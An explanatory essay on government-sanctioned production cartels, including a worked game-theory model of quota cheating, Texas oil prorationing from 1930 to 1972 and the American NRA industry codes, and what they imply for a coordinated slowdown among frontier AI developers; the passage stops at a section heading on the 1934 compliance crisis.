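# Government-sanctioned production cartels and what they imply for a coordinated AI slowdown

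## Why output agreements tend to break, and what government backing changes

A production cartel is an agreement among competing producers to limit how much each of them makes or sells. Competition law generally forbids companies from making such agreements privately, but governments have permitted, organised or compelled them in oil, rubber, tin, coffee and steel, and in the 1930s across most of American industry. The history of these government-sanctioned cartels is relevant to whether an agreement to slow down would hold among the companies building the most capable AI systems, which became a practical question in 2026.

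The four biggest AI laboratories themselves endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). These laboratories are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new law or real enforcement by the start of December.

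A coordinated slowdown, in which several frontier developers together limit the pace of capability gains, differs in purpose from a price cartel. Oil producers restrict output to raise their profits. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written on behalf of the AI company Anthropic, says the aim of a slowdown is to give risk prevention time to keep up. Aidan Gomez, head of the competing Canadian AI company Cohere, rejects the distinction and calls the plan "a cartel by any other name" (quoted in Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026). Under either kind of agreement, a member that presses ahead while its rivals hold back may gain at their expense, and economists have studied that temptation most closely in cartels.

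### The gain from exceeding a quota

In a simple example, four identical firms sell in a market where the price equals 100 minus the total number of units they sell in a period. Each unit costs 20 to make. A single owner of all four firms would maximize profit by selling 40 units at a price of 60, earning 40 on each unit and 1,600 in total. The four firms can reach the same result by agreeing to a quota, or maximum output per period, of 10 units each. Each firm then earns 400.

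Now suppose that one firm sells an eleventh unit, and the price falls from 60 to 59. That firm earns 39 on each of its 11 units, or 429, which is 29 more than before. The other three still sell 10 units each, so each loses 10. The group loses 1 overall, but the firm that sold the extra unit gains because the other three bear most of the loss from the lower price. Every member of a production cartel has this incentive, which explains why members exceed their quotas even when they sincerely want the agreement to survive.

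A firm cheats when it exceeds its quota while still claiming to be a member in good standing. If the other three firms hold at 10 units each, the price equals 70 minus the cheat's output, and the cheat earns the most by producing 25 units rather than just 11. The price then falls to 45, and the cheat earns 625 while the other three earn 250 each.

If all four firms reason this way, output rises until no firm can earn more by changing only its own output. Economists call this the Cournot outcome. Here, each firm produces 16 units and earns 256 at a price of 36.

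| Situation | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four comply | 10 | 60 | 400 (C) |
| One cheats | 25 for the cheat, 10 for the others | 45 | 625 for the cheat (D), 250 for the others |
| All four compete | 16 | 36 | 256 (N) |

In a single period, then, a firm earns more by cheating than by complying, whether the others comply or compete. If the others compete and sell 16 units each, a firm that complies by selling 10 would earn only 220.

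### Why the speed of detection matters

Firms that sell in the same market month after month can threaten to punish cheating. The simplest threat is that once the others notice that a firm has cheated, they will all go back to competing permanently. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) attributes this strategy to the economist James Friedman. Whether the threat works depends on how much a firm cares about later profits and on how long it can cheat before the others respond.

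Let δ be the weight that a firm places on next period's profit, so that a profit of 100 one period from now is worth 100δ today. Let k be the detection lag, the number of periods between the start of cheating and the response. A firm that complies forever earns C in every period, and the stream is worth C/(1 − δ). A firm that cheats earns D for k periods and N in every period after that, which is worth [D(1 − δ^k) + Nδ^k]/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

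C ≥ D − δ^k (D − N), or δ^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With the four firms' numbers, the right-hand side is 225/369, or 0.61. If the others respond after one period, each firm must value next period's profit at no less than 61 per cent of today's. The required δ rises to 0.78 with a lag of two periods and to 0.88 with a lag of four.

These figures are harder to meet than interest rates alone suggest, because δ also includes the chance that the agreement will still exist next period. A δ of 0.88 corresponds to an interest rate of about 13 per cent per period, and few companies discount the future that steeply over a month or a quarter. But at an interest rate of 5 per cent per period and a detection lag of four, a firm does better by cheating if it sees more than about a 7 per cent chance per period of the agreement ending for some unrelated reason, so doubts about whether a cartel will last can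 cause it to collapse.

Agreements are also harder to sustain with more members. In this kind of market, with a lag of one period, two firms need a δ of 0.53, while ten need 0.75. In a larger group, each member has a smaller share of the joint profit to protect and more rivals to take sales from.

A cartel that cannot detect cheating sooner can make its agreement easier to keep by restricting output less. If the four firms set quotas of 13 units instead of 10, the price is 48 and each firm earns 364, which preserves three quarters of the gain over the competitive profit that full restriction would bring. The one-period gain from cheating drops from 225 to about 56, and with a detection lag of four periods the required δ falls from 0.88 to 0.76.

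### Secret price cuts

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, the classic account of how colluding sellers detect cheating, the Chicago economist George Stigler (1964) assumed that a few large sellers would always like to collude and asked why they so often fail. His answer was that policing the agreement is a problem of information. Any member that can violate it secretly will earn more than by conforming, so the others must be able to detect violations. Sellers seldom see one another's invoices, so the evidence is usually indirect, such as the loss of their own customers.

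Customers leave for many reasons, so a cartel member can only infer cheating statistically. *An Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. That could easily be bad luck, whereas the same proportion of losses over a longer game, 400 rounds out of 1,000, could not. A cartel member likewise has to wait for evidence to accumulate, while the cheat keeps profiting. The detection lag in the four-firm example is largely this wait.

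Stigler calculated that secret discounts are easier to detect when a seller gives them to more customers. If rivals have a 1 per cent chance of learning about each discount, a seller that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being found out, and one that gives them to 1,000 is practically certain to be. He therefore expected agreements to hold when there are many small buyers and to fail when there are a few large ones. He also expected them to hold when the buyer is a government that opens sealed bids in public, because rivals can see every price. Sellers can also detect cheating more easily by pooling information. In one of his cases, with ten sellers and 100 customers, a cheat could raise its sales by about half without giving any single rival grounds for suspicion, but by only about 29 per cent if the other nine pooled their information.

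Stigler concluded that if detection stays slow and incomplete, the members must set a price not much above the competitive one. Moving from quotas of 10 to quotas of 13 is the same concession. Stigler added that collusion becomes less feasible as its basis becomes less clear, and he gave the direction of research as an example of a matter on which rivals could hardly agree on a common policy.

He did not regard his tests as strong support for his theory. In American steel sales of 1939, mills gave the largest discounts on the products whose prices varied most from buyer to buyer, as he predicted. He also found higher profits in the most concentrated industries, but other theories predict that too. He warned that conspiracies that don't collapse are less likely to be discovered, so the known cases exaggerate how often cartels fail. This bias is weaker for sanctioned cartels, which operate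 openly and leave records whether they succeed or fail.

### When weak demand looks like cheating

Suppose the four firms can see only the market price, and it falls from 60 to 45. One firm may have raised its output to 25 units. It is equally possible that all four kept to their quotas and that demand slumped, so buyers will now pay 15 less for any given quantity. Either change would lower the price to 45, so the firms cannot tell from the price alone which one happened.

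Green and Porter modeled this problem. In their model, cartel members agree on a trigger price and restrict output while the market price stays above it. If the price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods, then return to the agreement. A firm that overproduces gains immediately but makes this kind of price war more likely. The cartel holds when, for each member, the extra profit from producing one more unit equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

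Under such an arrangement nobody cheats, but price wars still happen because weak demand alone eventually pushes the price below the trigger. When a war starts, each member can work out that the others complied. They fight it anyway, because if they excused low prices whenever demand might be to blame, overproduction would carry no risk and each of them would begin to overproduce. Policing an agreement with poor information therefore requires periodically punishing members who complied.

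Two features of the model matter for sanctioned cartels. First, the firms can't single out a suspected cheater, so punishment lowers everyone's profits. Second, members may choose to restrict output less than a monopolist would, because this reduces the gain from cheating and allows price wars to be rarer and shorter. Occasional price collapses are part of how the cartel works, though an outsider could easily mistake them for signs that it had failed.

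### The temptation of booms

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) changes one assumption by letting every firm observe the state of demand before deciding how much to sell. Firms then don't mistake weak demand for cheating, and the agreement is instead most at risk when demand is strong. A firm that cheats in a boom has more business to take, but its punishment is the loss of profits in later periods, when demand will probably be closer to average.

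Suppose demand for the four firms' product surges for one period, so that the price is 140 minus total output, and everyone expects demand to return to normal afterwards. Full restriction now means 15 units each and a profit of 900 per firm. A firm that cheated would sell 37.5 units and earn about 1,406. It would gain 506, compared with 225 in an ordinary period, while the later punishment would be no larger than before. With a one-period detection lag, the required δ rises from 0.61 to 0.78, as much as if the lag had doubled.

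A well-run cartel can raise its quotas until the boom passes. If δ is 0.7, for instance, raising them from 15 units to about 16.7 is enough to remove the temptation to cheat, and the price is then 73, compared with the 80 a monopolist would have charged. Rotemberg and Saloner expected collusion to loosen in this way when demand rises. A cartel whose rules are too rigid to allow this would break down.

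Whether a boom increases the temptation to cheat depends on the shape of demand. It always does when firms choose quantities and demand is a straight line, as in the four-firm market. Rotemberg and Saloner constructed another case, with a differently shaped demand curve, in which a boom reduces the temptation. They also had to address an older view in industrial economics that slumps break cartels, especially in industries with high fixed costs, where firms with idle plant are desperate for orders.

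Their evidence against that view is suggestive. Among the railways that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s, the worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885. The railways shipped between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels in each of those years, and no more than 4.2 million in any other year from 1880 to 1886. The heavy traffic may partly have been an effect of the price wars, since cheap rail rates draw grain away from lake steamers. The closure of the Straits of Mackinac, which stopped lake shipping, is a better measure of demand for rail because no railway controlled it. The straits stayed closed for 58 to 69 days after 1 April in the three years of price war, which fits the theory, but they were also closed for 58 days in 1883, when the cartel held. Porter had looked for breakdowns on the same railways after unexpectedly weak demand, as the rival model predicts, and had not found them.

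The two models make different assumptions about what members know, so they are less opposed than they seem, and a real cartel may fit each at different times. In both, a sudden change in demand strains the agreement. The danger comes in bad years if members cannot tell a slump from cheating, and in good years if they can see demand clearly.

### What a government can add

So far the firms have had to police themselves. A government can make their agreement legal, force unwilling producers to comply, carry out inspections, impose penalties and control trade across the border.

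Besides protecting members from prosecution, legality makes an agreement easier to enforce. Stigler considered fixed output shares, with inspection of each member's production and compensation for departures from quota, the ideal method of enforcement, and he observed that legal cartels used it widely. Illegal cartels mostly cannot, because the method leaves traces in the output records, and the evidence that would expose a cheat would also convict every member. Members of a legal cartel can meet openly, share their figures and hire an auditor. Legal standing may also lengthen the members' horizon, which raises δ. A fixed expiry date has the opposite effect as it approaches, since a firm that begins to cheat within k periods of the end will never face a response.

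Compulsion deals with the outsider, a producer who can supply the market but is not bound by the agreement. Suppose one of the four firms declines to join and the other three restrict themselves to 10 units each. The outsider sells 25 units and earns 625, as the cheat did, but it has nothing to hide and its gain does not depend on how long detection takes. The three members earn 250 each, less than the 256 they would have earned with no agreement. Even their best quota, about 13.3 units, brings them only 267 each, while the outsider earns 400, as much as it would have made inside a complete cartel, and remains free to set its own output. Every firm would therefore like the others to form the agreement without it. Amodei drew a similar conclusion about AI in a second essay in November 2026, which VandeHei and Allen quote: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

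Inspection shortens the detection lag, because an official who can enter a plant, read a meter or demand accounts does not have to infer cheating from lost customers or a falling price. If inspection cuts the lag from four periods to one, the δ needed for compliance falls from 0.88 to 0.61. Inspectors can also tell cheating from weak demand, so members do not need price wars to deter cheating. Inspection helps only if there is something to measure and inspectors report what they find.

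Penalties replace the price war as a deterrent, and they fall only on the cheat, so the other members no longer have to damage their own profits to punish it. In the four-firm market, a firm that cheats undetected for four periods earns 900 more than it would by complying. A fine above that sum, with an allowance for delay and for the chance that the cheat is never caught, cancels the gain while the other three firms keep producing 10 units each. But the fine must rise when cheating becomes more profitable, because a sum that deters cheating in an ordinary year may be too small in a boom.

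Border control extends the agreement to producers whom domestic law cannot reach. Without it, foreign firms outside the agreement can sell into the market at the price that the members' restraint supports. A government can exclude their goods, tax them or admit a fixed amount. Customs posts are also a chokepoint, a stage through which nearly all output or inputs must pass, so officials can count exports there and enforce quotas on them. But one country's customs officers can protect only that country's market. If the product sells worldwide, the governments of the other producing countries, or of the countries that buy most of the output, also have to take part.

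## Texas oil, 1930 to 1972

American oil producers eventually received all these kinds of help, after several years in which Texas tried to restrict output and mostly failed. The trouble began on 3 October 1930, when a prospector named C.M. Joiner struck oil on a farm in Rusk County. The East Texas field he had found was 43 miles long and five miles wide, the largest yet discovered, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*. Thousands of small operators rushed to drill it. By the summer of 1931 they were pumping about 900,000 barrels a day, roughly two fifths of American output, just as the Depression was reducing demand. *State Energy Cartels* (Coleman, 2021) reports that the price of a barrel fell from 99 cents in October 1930 to 13 cents the following July. Some barrels later sold for two cents.

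East Texas operators had a stronger reason to overproduce than the four firms in the earlier example. Under the rule of capture, oil belonged to whoever brought it to the surface, even if it had seeped from beneath a neighbor's land. An operator who held back lost oil to the wells next door, whereas a firm that holds back in an ordinary market loses only some of that month's profit. New wells also flowed under natural pressure, so an extra barrel cost very little to produce.

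The race also damaged the oil fields. Pumping too fast lets the gas pressure escape and draws water into the oil, which leaves much of the oil in the ground for good. Texas therefore had two possible reasons to restrict output, saving oil and raising its price. For the next few years, whether the courts upheld its orders depended largely on which reason the judges thought it had.

### Court defeats and martial law

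The task fell to the Railroad Commission of Texas, a three-member body that the legislature had created in 1891 to regulate railways and had later put in charge of pipelines and of preventing waste in oil production. The Commission employed one engineer and no geologists. In April 1931 it ordered output from the whole field cut to 90,000 barrels a day, and opponents promptly obtained an injunction. In July three federal judges ruled in *MacMillan v. Railroad Commission of Texas* (1931) that state law let the Commission prevent physical waste but not restrict output to raise prices. In August the legislature wrote the same distinction into statute, specifically prohibiting limits based on market demand (Donoghue and Baker, *Stabilization*, 1933).

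Oklahoma's governor, William Murray, had already sent troops into his state's main fields on 4 August to control production until oil reached a dollar a barrel. About 1,200 producers met in East Texas and asked their own governor, Ross Sterling, to impose martial law on them. Sterling, a former president of the oil company Humble, declared a state of insurrection on 17 August and sent 1,100 soldiers, who closed every well in the field by noon the next day. In early September the Commission limited production to 400,000 barrels a day for the field and 225 for each well. The price rose almost overnight from two cents a barrel to 85, according to the Texas State Library.

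The limit per well encouraged operators to drill more wells, and the higher price made drilling worthwhile. The Commission had to cut the limit to 165 barrels per well and then to 145 within weeks, and to 75 by early 1932.

When a federal court restrained the Commission from enforcing its orders, Sterling told the commander of his troops to hold the wells to 165 barrels anyway. In December 1932 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that he had exceeded his authority. Judges also blocked all 19 orders the Commission issued that year. Tired of low prices, 90 per cent of East Texas operators signed a request for new limits in June 1932, and in November the legislature allowed the Commission to restrict output to reasonable market demand. A federal court finally accepted the Commission's orders in *Amazon Petroleum Corporation v. Railroad Commission* (1934).

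### Conservation and price support

The conservation argument had merit. By early 1931 the rush to pump had probably damaged the pressure in the East Texas reservoir. The Commission also acted against waste in later cases where price was not the main issue. In 1953 it shut down all 2,400 wells in the Spraberry field near Midland because many were burning off natural gas (Ayer 2016, in the Texas Supreme Court Historical Society's journal).

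But people at the time spoke openly about price. Murray had said he would withdraw the troops only when oil reached a dollar a barrel. *Martial Law* (1931), a dispatch from Austin in the Ashburton Guardian, reported that Sterling's soldiers were enforcing new conservation laws, which observers expected to raise the price by a dollar or more.

The two aims were easy to combine because for many years the same policy served both. Northcutt Ely, a lawyer whose 1933 book had proposed an agreement among the oil states, wrote in 1940 that a reservoir's best rate of production had nearly always been lower than the rate the market demanded. Coleman quotes him as concluding that limits set to match demand had therefore brought some of the benefits of conservation automatically.

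Conservation and price support called for different rules. A regulator concerned only with reservoirs would have set limits according to geology and discouraged unnecessary wells. The Commission changed its limits every month as stocks of oil rose and fell, and it approved thousands of wells that added little or nothing to the fields' potential output. When it stopped supporting the price in 1972, it kept the limits that protected reservoirs and dropped the rest. Conservation was a sincere reason for having some limits, but only price support explains why they were so tight for most of the period.

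### Hot oil

Despite the Commission's new powers, operators still produced more than the legal limit, and Texans called the excess "hot oil". In March 1933 the East Texas field was producing close to a million barrels a day against a limit of 400,000, and by May the price had fallen to four cents a barrel.

*Historical Transformations in the Oil Price Regime* describes how producers ran their wells at night, laid hidden pipelines and, in one case, dispensed oil from a secret store through bathroom taps. Some refineries in the field had illegal connections to wells. Once refined, the crude was ordinary gasoline, and buyers could not tell whether it had come from legal oil. According to *The Disconnect*, a podcast by the Austin radio station KUT, the big oil companies publicly condemned the trade in illegal "hot oil" but bought it themselves because it was cheap.

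Stigler thought cartels fail mainly because members cannot tell who is cheating. In East Texas the cheating was common knowledge, and the trade press printed weekly estimates of its volume. But the Commission could not trace the oil to particular wells and punish the owners. It paid its inspectors badly, some took bribes, and operators with shotguns turned others away.

Much of the hot oil had to leave Texas to find buyers, and the federal government, unlike the Commission, could regulate commerce across state lines. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt used the National Industrial Recovery Act, the New Deal law that also governed manufacturers, to ban interstate shipments of hot oil. The ban had little effect until the autumn of 1934, when Interior Secretary Harold Ickes required a certificate of legality, called a tender, for all oil leaving the state.

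*Boiling Oil*, a report in Time magazine, described the new Federal Tender Board at work in the East Texas town of Kilgore that November, when at least 100,000 barrels of hot oil a day were still flowing. For each application the board consulted the Railroad Commission's chief enforcement officer, Captain E.N. Stanley, who approved about one in seven. One shipper had paid a fine of 7½ cents a barrel on illegal oil, a small sum when crude was selling for about a dollar a barrel, and then persuaded a state court to order that he be given a tender for it. Stanley told the board to refuse him anyway. In response to the scheme, some 50 East Texas refiners agreed almost at once to raise their wholesale price for gasoline from five cents a gallon to 11.

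Tenders made cheating harder by shifting the burden of proof to the shipper, who had to show where the oil had come from. Inspectors no longer had to catch a well running at night. Officials could then compare a well's permitted output with the amounts that pipelines carried and refineries took in. They needed the refinery records because oil that went straight from a well to a refinery never appeared in a pipeline's accounts.

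In January 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, holding that Congress had handed too much of its power to the president. The case also exposed careless drafting. The opinion records that an executive order in September 1933, a month before the lawsuits began, had deleted the clause against exceeding quotas from the federal oil code, and that a second order restored it only a year later.

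Congress replied within weeks with the Connally Hot Oil Act of 22 February 1935. The act left each state to decide how much oil its wells could produce and made it a federal offence to ship the excess across state lines. Offenders faced up to six months in jail or a fine of $2,000, and the government could seize the oil. Seizure was a far better deterrent than the old fine because it took away the full value of every illegal barrel. A new tender board at Kilgore processed applications and worked with the Commission to inspect wells and identify offenders, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Geologic Survey*.

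The act was temporary at first, set to expire in June 1937. Congress had extended it by the time the Senate Finance Committee's *Prohibiting Shipment of Petroleum in Violation of State Law* (1939) recommended making it permanent. By one high estimate, hot oil made up nearly a tenth of American production in July 1934. Crude sold for $1.22 a barrel in 1937, which suggests that the policing worked, though the economic recovery must have helped too.

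### Dividing the market each month

Federal policing could enforce a state's limit but could not stop one state from raising its limit at the expense of the others. Under the federal oil code of 1933 to 1935, the East Texas field took nearly all of the cuts, more than half a million barrels a day, while Oklahoma raised its output by 70,000 and Kansas by 20,000. Texas resented this, so when the oil states negotiated an Interstate Oil Compact in 1935, it insisted on a loose advisory body. The resulting agreement had no binding quotas. Six states joined at first, and Congress ratified it that August.

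The Compact's stated purpose was to prevent physical waste, and its fifth article denied any aim of fixing prices. In *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972*, Libecap (1989) attributes this stance on prices to members' fear of prosecution under federal antitrust law and to Texas's fear that formal rules tying output to demand would transfer control of its wells from the Railroad Commission to the Compact.

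In practice the states relied on a forecast from the federal Bureau of Mines. Each month the Bureau estimated how much gasoline, fuel oil, kerosene and other products Americans would buy, worked out how much crude that would require, and divided the total among the states. It also reported how much oil was in storage. The state agencies received the figures in time to set the next month's limits. The states had not formally committed to following the forecasts, but Ely observed in 1938 that they had done so "within reasonable limits".

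The three Texas commissioners then met to set total production for the state. They looked mainly at oil stocks, cutting production when stocks were rising and increasing it when they were falling (Texas Observer, 2008). They expressed the total as a number of producing days per month. If they allowed 27 per cent of capacity, for example, a controlled well could produce about as much in a month as it would in eight days at full flow. Operators usually spread this over the month by running the well for part of each day.

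Finally, the Commission divided the state's total among fields and then among wells. A well's share, its "allowable", was a quota in the sense used earlier. Formulas differed from field to field. At the Hawkins field in 1944, the Commission allocated half of the permitted output equally among wells and half according to acreage, as *History of the Railroad Commission 1940-1959* records. If a field has N wells, a total area of A acres and a permitted output of Q barrels a day, this formula gives an owner with n wells on a acres

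q = ½Q(n/N) + ½Q(a/A).

Suppose that Q is 10,000 barrels a day, N is 100 wells and A is 4,000 acres. An owner with one well on 20 acres is allowed to produce 75 barrels a day. A second well on the same land raises this to 124, even though the field's total stays the same and the new well may not increase the amount of oil that can be recovered. The other owners together lose those 49 barrels a day and can regain them only by drilling too.

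Stripper wells, old wells producing ten barrels a day or less, were exempt from these limits. They were expensive to run, but their owners were numerous and politically powerful. In 1931 they made up 87 per cent of Oklahoma's wells. The exemption made the system popular, but it meant that the remaining wells had to make all the adjustments when demand changed. If exempt wells supply 30 of every 100 barrels, the others must cut their output by 14 per cent to reduce the total by 10 per cent.

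### How well the states held together

A cartel can respond to changes in demand by relying on a swing producer, a member that varies its own output to defend the agreement when others do not. Libecap found that Texas did not play this role, although it had some 46 per cent of American reserves in the mid-1930s. He compared how much each state's output varied relative to its average. A swing producer's output would have varied much more than that of the other states, but the states shared the adjustments. He concluded that political pressure within Texas prevented it from making them alone.

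Libecap also found that the cartel raised nominal oil prices and kept them steadier than earlier private efforts had. Prices fluctuated more between 1913 and 1933 than in the four decades that followed, even though large discoveries continued and known reserves grew by more than 36 per cent between 1938 and 1939. He acknowledged that discoveries before 1933 may have been larger in proportion to existing reserves, which could explain part of the difference. He also noted that prices barely moved when Alaskan discoveries added nearly a third to reserves in 1970, but this is weak evidence because that oil could not reach the market until a pipeline opened in 1977.

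Illinois posed the first serious test of the Compact, which it had joined while doing little to restrain a surge in its production after 1937. The price of crude fell from $1.22 to $1.07 by October 1938, and Kansas threatened to leave the Compact and demand federal controls. At an emergency meeting in August 1939, Texas cut its output first and the others followed, so production in the Compact states fell from 98 million barrels in July to 70 million in August. Ayer attributes this discipline partly to fear of federal control. The other states also had good reason to stay on good terms with Texas, since the Railroad Commission was holding back the largest supply of cheap oil in the country. The pressure eased as the Illinois fields soon passed their peak and wartime demand grew.

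Louisiana caused a longer crisis. Its output rose by 62 per cent between 1958 and 1963, and to compensate, the Commission cut the Texas limit from 48 per cent of capacity in 1956 to 27 per cent in 1962. The price fell only from $3.07 in 1957 to $2.92 in 1963, but angry Texas producers campaigned for the legislature to set the limits itself or give the job to a new agency, and the commissioners gave in and raised the limits. *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (Libecap and Smith, 2001) also found that Texas had limited room to adjust its output to suit the cartel. The agreement survived both crises, partly because the state causing each one began to run out of easily produced oil.

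### Surplus wells and foreign oil

The Commission won small producers' political support for the system by granting exceptions to its rules on well spacing and output per well. This led to thousands of marginal wells, whose costs passed to consumers, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Power Years*. The production limits fell hardest on the newest and cheapest wells, which made oil more expensive to produce than necessary. Part of the gain from higher prices therefore went into drilling and pumping instead of profit.

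Higher prices also attracted foreign producers. Imports rose from the equivalent of 2 per cent of domestic production in 1937 to 11 per cent by 1955. During the 1960s Persian Gulf crude cost about $1.80 a barrel and Texas crude about $3. Each barrel that Texas held back now made room for a foreign one, and neither the Connally Act nor the Compact could prevent this.

The state agencies, led by the Railroad Commission, lobbied Congress for protection from imports. In 1959 the federal government introduced mandatory import quotas, with preferential treatment for Canada and Mexico. The cartel, which had begun by controlling wells in a few Texas counties, now depended on these quotas to help preserve the gap between American and foreign prices. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics notes that the quotas also depressed the price of Persian Gulf oil by partly closing the American market, which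 was one of the grievances that led exporters to found OPEC in 1960.

### The end of restriction, and the attempt to revive it

A production limit has an effect only while producers could sell more than it allows. American output peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, while consumption kept growing. By 1972 the country needed imports as well as all the oil its wells could produce, so holding back Texas oil no longer served any purpose. On 16 March the Commission set the next month's allowable at 100 per cent, so Texas wells could run at full capacity. No member had broken the agreement, and no court had struck it down.

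When Texas stopped restricting production, it also lost its spare capacity. During the Suez Crisis of 1956 and the Six-Day War of 1967, Arab producers could not credibly threaten Europe and the United States with an embargo because idle Texas wells could have replaced much of the lost supply. When the Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, Texas had no spare capacity to make up the shortfall.

The Commission considered restricting output again in 2020, after world oil prices collapsed in March. Two Texas producers, Pioneer Natural Resources and Parsley Energy, asked it on 30 March to impose limits. It held hearings in April and dismissed the request on 5 May (Sigler and Shelton 2020, *Impressions from the TRRC's Historic Decision Against Prorationing*). The commissioners maintained that low prices would reduce production and balance the market without an order, according to an essay in Phenomenal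 World (2020) that favored reviving the limits. According to the same essay, American producers did cut back quickly, but they might resume production just as quickly once prices recovered.

Texas would also have gained much less from restriction than it had in 1935. In the Compact's early decades, the United States produced about 60 per cent of the world's oil. By 2020 no country produced more than about an eighth. Coleman argues that a producer of that size cannot profit by cutting output alone, because others ship more oil and the price hardly rises. The proposal in Phenomenal World therefore called for the United States to set its output jointly with OPEC and its partners, which the three Texas commissioners had no power to do.

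## Compulsory limits on manufacturers: American industry codes and European steel

The ban on shipping hot oil was a small part of the National Industrial Recovery Act, which Congress passed on 16 June 1933 chiefly to raise wages and prices in manufacturing. For almost two years, the act allowed hundreds of American industries to run legal cartels under industry codes. In 1980 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, imposed production quotas on its steel companies. Both the codes and the quotas bound individual firms, as Texas had bound the owners of oil wells. Many of the American codes became ineffective within a year. The European quotas lasted nearly eight years, although one large German producer openly defied them.

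### How industries wrote their own rules

The act's supporters blamed the Depression on "cut-throat" competition and wanted firms to cooperate as they had during the First World War. The act, as reproduced in the International Labour Office's *National Recovery Measures in the United States* (1933), let a trade association propose a "code of fair competition". Once the president approved the code, it applied to the whole industry, including firms outside the association. If an industry proposed no code and the president found abuses in it, he could impose one. Anything a firm did to comply with a code was exempt from the antitrust laws, and the president could tax or limit imports that endangered a code.

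Congress required that the associations be representative, that the codes not promote monopoly, and that every code set minimum wages and maximum hours and protect collective bargaining. Taylor and Klein (2008) report in *An Anatomy of a Cartel*, the most detailed study of how firms came to ignore the codes, that the average hourly wage rose from 35 to 43 cents in the first year. Many businessmen believed that higher wages would increase demand for everyone's goods. But a firm could pay its own workers less and still benefit from what its rivals' workers spent, so the wage rules gave it a second reason to cheat.

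Companies negotiated their codes at national industry conferences. An advisory board then reviewed each draft for the National Recovery Administration (NRA), the agency that ran the program. According to Taylor's *Buy Now! Buy Here!*, the board included representatives of labor, consumers and industry, as well as two of the agency's lawyers. More than 700 applications arrived in the first six weeks, too many for officials to read every provision, so the early codes came closest to what an unrestricted cartel would have written. The government eventually approved 765 codes and supplements.

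More than 400 of the codes required firms to file their prices with the industry's code authority and give notice of any change, which addressed Stigler's problem of secret discounts. The iron and steel code also prohibited new blast furnaces and steelmaking capacity. Hosiery makers had to report their shipments every week and their output, costs, stocks and equipment every month. A few rules were extremely specific. The handkerchief code, for example, defined which hems a maker could call "hand rolled".

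### Machine hours in cotton mills

Roosevelt provisionally approved the first code, for cotton textiles, on 9 July 1933. He wanted the approval to lapse after four months unless he renewed it, but the industry asked him to drop this condition, and he did so a week later in *Executive Order 6206-A* (Roosevelt, 1933).

The cotton code restricted an input. A mill could sell as much cloth as it liked, but it could not run its spindles or looms for more than two shifts of 40 hours a week. Its maximum weekly output was therefore

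number of machines × 80 hours × output per machine-hour.

In the 80 hours a week that the code allowed, a mill with 1,000 looms that each wove five yards an hour could produce 400,000 yards. If it had previously run three 40-hour shifts, the code cut its output by a third. A mill that had been running only one shift could double its production without breaking the rule. The limit restricted the busiest mills most and left much unused capacity elsewhere.

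Hours are easier to check than yards of cloth, because anyone can tell whether a mill is running at night. Proposals to limit the compute that AI developers use would restrict an input in the same way. However, a firm can respond to a limit on hours by using more or better machines. The National Recovery Administration's *Amendments to Code of Fair Competition for the Cotton Textile Industry* (1933) let the industry's own committee recommend that mills register their machinery and obtain a certificate before adding to it. Mills could still replace old machines freely, and the machine-hour rule did not limit how fast the new ones ran.

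The amendments, which Roosevelt approved that November, extended the limit to thread makers and to plants that bleached, dyed and printed cloth. Mills that finished only cloth from their own looms could run most of their finishing machinery for as long as that work required. The limit on looms already capped how much cloth these mills had to finish.

Mills apparently still produced too much under the eighty-hour limit. The fifth volume of the official *Codes of Fair Competition* lists additional temporary limits for particular groups of mills, including makers of carded yarn, wide bed sheeting and fine goods. According to *National Recovery Administration*, an entry in an encyclopedia of North Carolina history, excess supply persisted in the state under the code, labor disputes multiplied, and textile workers began a three-week general strike in September 1934.

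### The Blue Eagle

Most industries needed months to agree on a code. In the meantime, Roosevelt invited employers to sign a temporary "blanket code" that set minimum wages of 35 to 40 cents an hour and shortened the working week. Firms that signed could display a Blue Eagle emblem with the slogan "We Do Our Part", and the government urged consumers to buy only from them. Hugh Johnson, the head of the NRA, predicted that losing the emblem would be "a sentence of economic death".

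The White House received 10,000 telegrams of support the day after the announcement. When Lansing, Michigan ran out of Blue Eagle emblems, the postmaster asked shoppers to be patient with merchants who had none. Even shopkeepers without employees, to whom the act did not apply, asked for the emblem because they feared a boycott. Johnson reported that 96 per cent of commercial and industrial firms had signed up by November.

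Henry Ford refused to sign the automobile code. Newspapers attacked him as unpatriotic, and Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Maine announced that their governments would stop buying Ford vehicles. Johnson was relying on this kind of public pressure. He disliked litigation, and the NRA's lawyers hesitated to prosecute because they feared judges would find the act unconstitutional.

The law did provide for stronger penalties. A violator faced a fine of up to $500, up to six months in prison, or both, and each day counted as a new offense. Taylor and Klein point out that $500 would buy 1,250 hours of labor at the minimum wage, a severe penalty for a small firm. The fine was much less severe for a large firm. A manufacturer that underpaid 5,000 workers by five cents an hour would save $2,000 in an eight-hour day, four times the maximum fine for that day.

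The NRA could not impose fines or prison sentences itself. To seek either, it had to refer the case to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. It set up its Compliance Division only in October 1933, with 54 offices and about 1,400 staff. After a written complaint, a field officer investigated and tried to persuade the firm to comply. If that failed, the local director called the owner in. The case then went to Washington for a closed hearing, after which the firm could promise in writing to comply. Johnson ordered a firm to hand its Blue Eagle to the local postmaster only if it broke that promise. The first owner to lose the emblem ran a restaurant in Gary, Indiana, and he promptly said he would try to regain it.

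### The compliance crisis of 1934

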